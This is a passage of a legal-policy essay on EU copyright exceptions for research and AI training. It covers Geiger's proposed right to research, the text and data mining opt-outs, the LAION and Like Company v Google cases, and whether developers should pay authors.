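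Geiger's main reply is that publishers privatise knowledge that public universities produced with public money, and that the same universities then pay to read it. He makes this argument with Damian Boeselager, a member of the European Parliament, in Geiger and Jütte's 2026 volume. Sganga and colleagues add that publishers finance the review, editing and marketing of an article but not the research behind it. This is a good reason to limit publishers' control over publicly funded articles, but Geiger and Jütte's access duty would also cover newspaper archives, where the argument is much weaker because the newspaper paid its own reporters.

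On licensing, Geiger and Jütte can point out that publishers would still get paid. Senftleben and colleagues argue that sharing subscriptions within a project would cost publishers little, because a Portuguese university would hardly have subscribed to Swedish journals anyway. This argument is convincing for national journals but not for a leading international one, which both universities would otherwise buy. Geiger and Jütte would also give rightholders some discretion over how they provide access, so a publisher concerned about security could presumably offer a secure portal instead of handing over files.

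### Where reform stands

The Commission began reviewing the CDSM Directive in 2026. On 13 May it asked for evidence on a "targeted initiative" on copyright, which Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation, lists as a planned directive. Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* reports that a harmonised research exception and an EU-wide secondary publication right could both be under consideration. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU report exposes trade-offs in boosting access to scientific research*, a Commission-backed study set out these two options in May 2024, and external experts followed it with a report on the economics of scientific publishing.

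Neither option would oblige publishers to sell access. The Commission's review survey also did not ask how well the directive's existing protection against contract terms and digital locks works. Wolters Kluwer's commentator takes this as a sign that officials see no problem there. If so, legislators may make the research exception mandatory but still let publishers exclude it by contract.

Research organisations are pushing for more. LIBER (2026), the association of European research libraries, asked for a mandatory, broadly worded research exception and a binding secondary publication right. In its response, the European University Association stressed that differing national rules create legal uncertainty for cross-border projects.

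A further consultation closed on 3 November 2026. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* lists copyright in scientific research as one of four topics, alongside the use of protected content in AI, online piracy, and payments to performers and music producers. The Commission asked about problems and possible measures, but had not committed to legislating.

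A separate law, the European Research Area (ERA) Act, could also change the rules. In *EU Commission launches public consultation on ERA Act*, STM, the scientific publishers' trade association, said the Act was expected in the third quarter of 2026. In its *Submission to the open consultation on the ERA Act* (2026), COMMUNIA asked for the Act to include a mandatory research exception that contracts cannot override, and a fast administrative procedure for researchers blocked by digital locks. The Commission's research department and its digital department, which handles copyright, have both been consulting on research exceptions. It could matter a lot which department leads, because the research department has consulted researchers and funders directly, while the digital department's review survey offered ten categories for rightholders and only one for research.

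## Data mining and model training, in science and beyond

Geiger thinks the EU's copyright exceptions fail even researchers who mine text and data, who should need a right to research less than most because mining is one of the few kinds of research for which the exceptions are mandatory. In 2021 he compared the EU's AI strategy to a football team without strikers, because the EU wanted its companies to develop AI while its copyright law left it unclear whether much of the necessary copying was legal.

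### Geiger's criticism of the mining exceptions

Start-ups, journalists and researchers without an institution have to use Article 4, which Geiger would have considered a major advance if it had no opt-out. He expected rightholders, who mostly disliked the exception, to opt out routinely. A newspaper's data team could then mine only the sources whose rightholders had not opted out.

Geiger suggested that member states could limit the damage by making the opt-out harder to use, for instance by requiring rightholders to register their reservations or by accepting only reasonable ones. He also thought freedom of information might require a narrow reading of the opt-out. But the directive doesn't require rightholders to give reasons, so a reasonableness test would stretch its wording considerably.

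Geiger criticizes the directive for not explaining whether a company that mines data under a research contract with a university can itself benefit from Article 3. This gap is rather awkward because the EU encourages such partnerships in its own funding calls.

Geiger also objects to the lawful-access condition, because miners often can't tell whether the person who posted a text online had the right to do so. Flynn and colleagues argue that the source of a copy should not matter as long as the use doesn't harm a market. If a university keeps its collection private, they see no reason to care whether one of the copies technically breached a library's licence. Their argument is plausible for a single file, but a university that cancelled its subscriptions and mined a pirate library would clearly harm the publishers' market.

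Even researchers with a subscription can have trouble mining. Kacper Szkalej, one of the scholars behind the research exemption proposal, argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* (2025) that the access condition can make Article 3 unworkable. Because researchers have to ask for access before they can mine, rightholders can set commercial and technical terms that restrict mining they cannot legally forbid.

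The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE) reports a similar problem on the open web. Websites that block crawlers to keep AI companies out can also block universities, even though the opt-out does not apply to universities. EARE wants rightholders to be required to resolve such lockouts within 72 hours, as Slovenian law already requires for digital locks. EARE's nine members all stand to gain from broader exceptions: Microsoft, which convened the alliance in 2017, two industry groups (BSA | The Software Alliance and Allied for Startups), five library associations and the library of University College London.

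### Does building a dataset count as research?

A German case tested the scope of the research exception. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled a free dataset of several billion image links and captions that developers could use to train image generators. To check that the captions matched the images, it downloaded them, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim. According to the law firm REVERA, the court held that creating the dataset was mining for non-commercial scientific purposes, and did not decide whether the Article 4 exception applied.

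The court reasoned that research includes preparatory steps, so creating a dataset can count even if the dataset contains no new knowledge, as long as people can use it to find some later. It didn't matter that commercial companies could also use LAION's dataset. On appeal, Hamburg's higher court also ruled for LAION in December 2025 and found that both mining exceptions applied. The stock photo site's terms had prohibited automated use, but the court did not consider that wording machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy.

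This is close to what Geiger and Jütte want, since the courts considered the purpose of the copying and read "research" generously, though they did so without a separate right to research. An obvious worry for publishers is that a company could let a non-profit do the copying under the research exception and then train on whatever it releases. The company would still need a legal basis for its own copies, but the non-profit would have done much of the work for it.

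### A project in three countries

Suppose a German university, a Polish university and an Italian company want to build a language model that answers questions about medical research. They plan to collect text, train the model, share the dataset, publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and eventually let the company sell a service.

The universities may collect articles from journals they subscribe to and pages that anyone can read online, whether or not the owners have opted out. The company has to leave out anything whose owner has opted out, so its collection will probably be smaller. EARE reports that Poland exempts only research that does not aim at direct or indirect financial gain, a condition the directive does not contain, so the planned service might disqualify the Polish university. A Slovak university would be worse off, because Slovakia's version of Article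 3 leaves out research organisations.

Geiger and Jütte's right depends on the purpose of the research, so it would count against such national restrictions and could also protect the company's researchers. The universities could ask publishers for paid access to journals they don't subscribe to.

Training is the easiest step, provided the universities do it. They can work from the copies they already hold, and they may use the company's computers. Under Italian law, mining expressly covers the development of AI models, including generative ones. But if the company runs the training for its own product, it has to rely on Article 4 for its copies, and it's unclear where the joint research ends and product development begins. EU legislation offers little help because it barely defines scientific research, as *Mission without definition no more* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) points out. A right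 to research would give judges a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the project's favour, though they would still have to decide what counts as research.

Sharing the dataset is much harder, because the mining exceptions only cover copying and extraction. German law lets researchers share a collection with a limited circle of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check its quality. It is doubtful that this permission still applies once the files are in Poland, and in 2020 Flynn and colleagues found no law anywhere that explicitly allowed researchers to share such a database across borders. The partners could share a list of links instead and each download the pages again, but some would have changed or disappeared.

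The mandatory research exception discussed in Brussels could solve this within the EU if it covered sharing. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, goes further in its *Key Issues* for the Commission's autumn consultation. It would let researchers make mined datasets public so that others can reproduce their results. That seems fine for word counts or links, but a public dataset of complete journal articles would be a free substitute for the journals.

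EU reform would not be enough if an American university joined the project. Flynn and colleagues, who include Geiger, therefore called on the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for intellectual property, to take the lead. They want a rule for sharing lawfully made research materials across borders, modelled on the Marrakesh Treaty, which lets organisations send accessible copies of books to blind readers in other countries. They also want WIPO to advise states on how to stop contracts and digital locks from overriding mining exceptions, and to recommend a general fairness test for research uses.

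Under that test, a commercial purpose would be one factor to weigh but would not rule out the exception. Their example is BlueDot, a private company whose software analysed 100,000 news reports a day in 65 languages and detected the coronavirus outbreak. The Marrakesh precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because publishers were selling few books that blind people could read, whereas researchers are the main customers for many of the works in a research dataset.

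Publishing the weights raises a different problem, because the exceptions don't mention trained models. If the weights hold only statistical patterns, copyright gives publishers no claim to them. But language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. The partners would therefore want to test their model for memorised articles before releasing it. A right to research would probably not help them much with this, since distributing someone else's article word for word goes beyond using it to find something out.

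The universities' earlier copying does not become unlawful under Article 3 when the company starts selling its service, though under the Polish rule it might have been unlawful from the start. The universities may keep the collection for scientific research, but the company cannot use it to train the next version of its product. It would have to collect the text again under Article 4 and respect the opt-outs. Geiger would let the company train without permission but require it to pay.

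LAREINA, a partnership between Finnish universities and companies led by the University of Helsinki and Aalto University, develops AI infrastructure for languages such as Finnish and Sámi. EARE reports, citing the researchers, that unclear contract terms and copyright concerns delayed the project during model development. There is little written Sámi to train on, so losing a single newspaper archive could matter much more than it would for English. But EARE doesn't say how long the delays were or which rules caused them, and better contracts might have prevented some of them.

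### Like Company v Google

The company in the example can rely on Article 4 only if that exception covers the training of generative models. Legislators adopted it in 2019, well before chatbots became popular, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it does. The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice gave the Court a chance to settle the question.

The publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The publisher's main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini, when asked to summarise the article, described a special pool and gave its dimensions, neither of which was in the original. A Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the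 chatbot's answers.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges but does not decide the case, recommended that they reject both training questions as hypothetical. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives his two reasons: nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and Like Company was relying on the press publishers' right, which covers only the online use of press publications. Szpunar does not consider training an online use.

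He answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In his view, training involves reproducing works, but the mining exception generally permits it, and the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers still need lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Publishers can still opt out.

This is good news for AI companies, but they shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, says some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues, contrary to his view, that the mining exception is a poor fit for generative uses under the three-step test.

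The Court had not ruled by late November. If it follows Szpunar's advice, its judgment will concern only the chatbot's answers and not training. It may rule on training fairly soon, because two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are already pending, as João Pedro Quintais notes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026).

If Szpunar is right, a company can train a model without claiming to do research, and would need a right to research mainly to get past an opt-out. Some companies would have a strong claim to this right. Geiger counts mining by private actors as research, and a drug company that trains a model to predict side effects is looking for new knowledge in the same way as a hospital. It is harder to argue that a company is looking for new knowledge when it trains a chatbot on novels so that the chatbot can write more of them.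 Its customers' use of the chatbot for research would not strengthen its claim, just as people's use of laptops for research does not entitle laptop manufacturers to free components.

### Permission, payment or neither

For commercial training, Geiger proposes a statutory remuneration right, a right to be paid for a use that the law allows without permission. In 2021 he argued that the EU could have attached such a right, rather than an opt-out, to commercial mining. A developer that needs millions of works cannot negotiate with every owner, but it can pay into a common scheme. In 2024 he applied the idea to generative AI in *The Forgotten Creator*, written with Vincenzo Iaia, and in *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI*.

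The proposal follows fairly naturally from Geiger's view of human rights. The right to research counts against letting an owner veto the copying. But Article 27(2) of the Universal Declaration also protects authors' material interests, and a model that produces articles or illustrations may take work away from the people whose writing or art it was trained on. Payment protects those interests without blocking the research. Since the human right belongs to authors, the money should go to them, not only to the companies that own their copyrights. By the same reasoning, there would be little reason to charge a linguist who only counts words in novels.

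EU law may leave room for something like Geiger's proposal. Belgium gives authors and performers who have signed away their exclusive rights an inalienable right to payment from streaming and content-sharing services. Advocate General Szpunar found that EU law does not in principle preclude such a mechanism, although some of Belgium's detailed rules breach it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). That case isn't about AI, and in Belgium someone has still given permission for the use, which Geiger's proposal would not require.

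It would also be hard to divide the money. If a developer with a billion euros in revenue paid 1% of it to ten million authors, each would get one euro, before administrative costs. A much higher rate would help authors more, but it would also give developers more reason to train outside the EU. And an author who objects to AI on principle would be paid for something she never wanted to happen. Article 27(2) protects moral interests as well as material ones, and money doesn't obviously satisfy the moral ones.

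Rightholders want to keep control and sell licences. They can argue that a property right normally includes the right to refuse, and that developers with billions to spend on computers can afford to pay for text. Licensing clearly works in some cases. EARE cites reports that OpenAI agreed to pay $250 million over five years for content from the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, and an estimated $25–30 million over three years to the publisher Axel Springer. A negotiated price reflects what a work is worth to the developer, whereas an official setting a flat rate can only guess that value. Once such a market exists, training without payment arguably conflicts with the work's normal exploitation and so fails the three-step test.

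This argument is strong for large publishers with valuable archives but much weaker for a freelance illustrator, whom no AI company will approach for a deal. EARE adds that most universities and public-private research projects could never afford such deals. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in Like Company's case warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or how they share in the revenue.

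Others would allow training without permission or payment. They can argue that a model mostly learns facts and patterns, which copyright never protected, and that authors can still sue if its output copies their work. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief from the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) describes a trade-off between easier access to training data and direct benefits for its owners. Biga argues that restrictions can stop countries from developing models suited to their own languages and cultures, and that an exception without restrictions could bring larger economic gains than the EU's current one. Biga still calls the opt-out "balanced" and mainly asks for clear, machine-readable standards.

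Free training can leave creators with no remedy for lost income, because suing over output only helps against copying. If readers generate their own romances and stop buying a novelist's books, she loses income but has no claim unless the new stories copy hers. Some supporters of broader exceptions would compensate creators in other ways. EARE proposes EU funding for the creative sector, which would make taxpayers cover a cost that AI companies create. Creative Commons suggests a levy that pays into a fund for open information, without giving anyone an individual right to remuneration.

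Geiger's solution seems the best way to take both research and authors seriously, at least for models that compete with the people whose work they were trained on. It may face political resistance, however. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that called for fair remuneration but rejected a global licence that would let AI companies train in exchange for a flat-rate payment.
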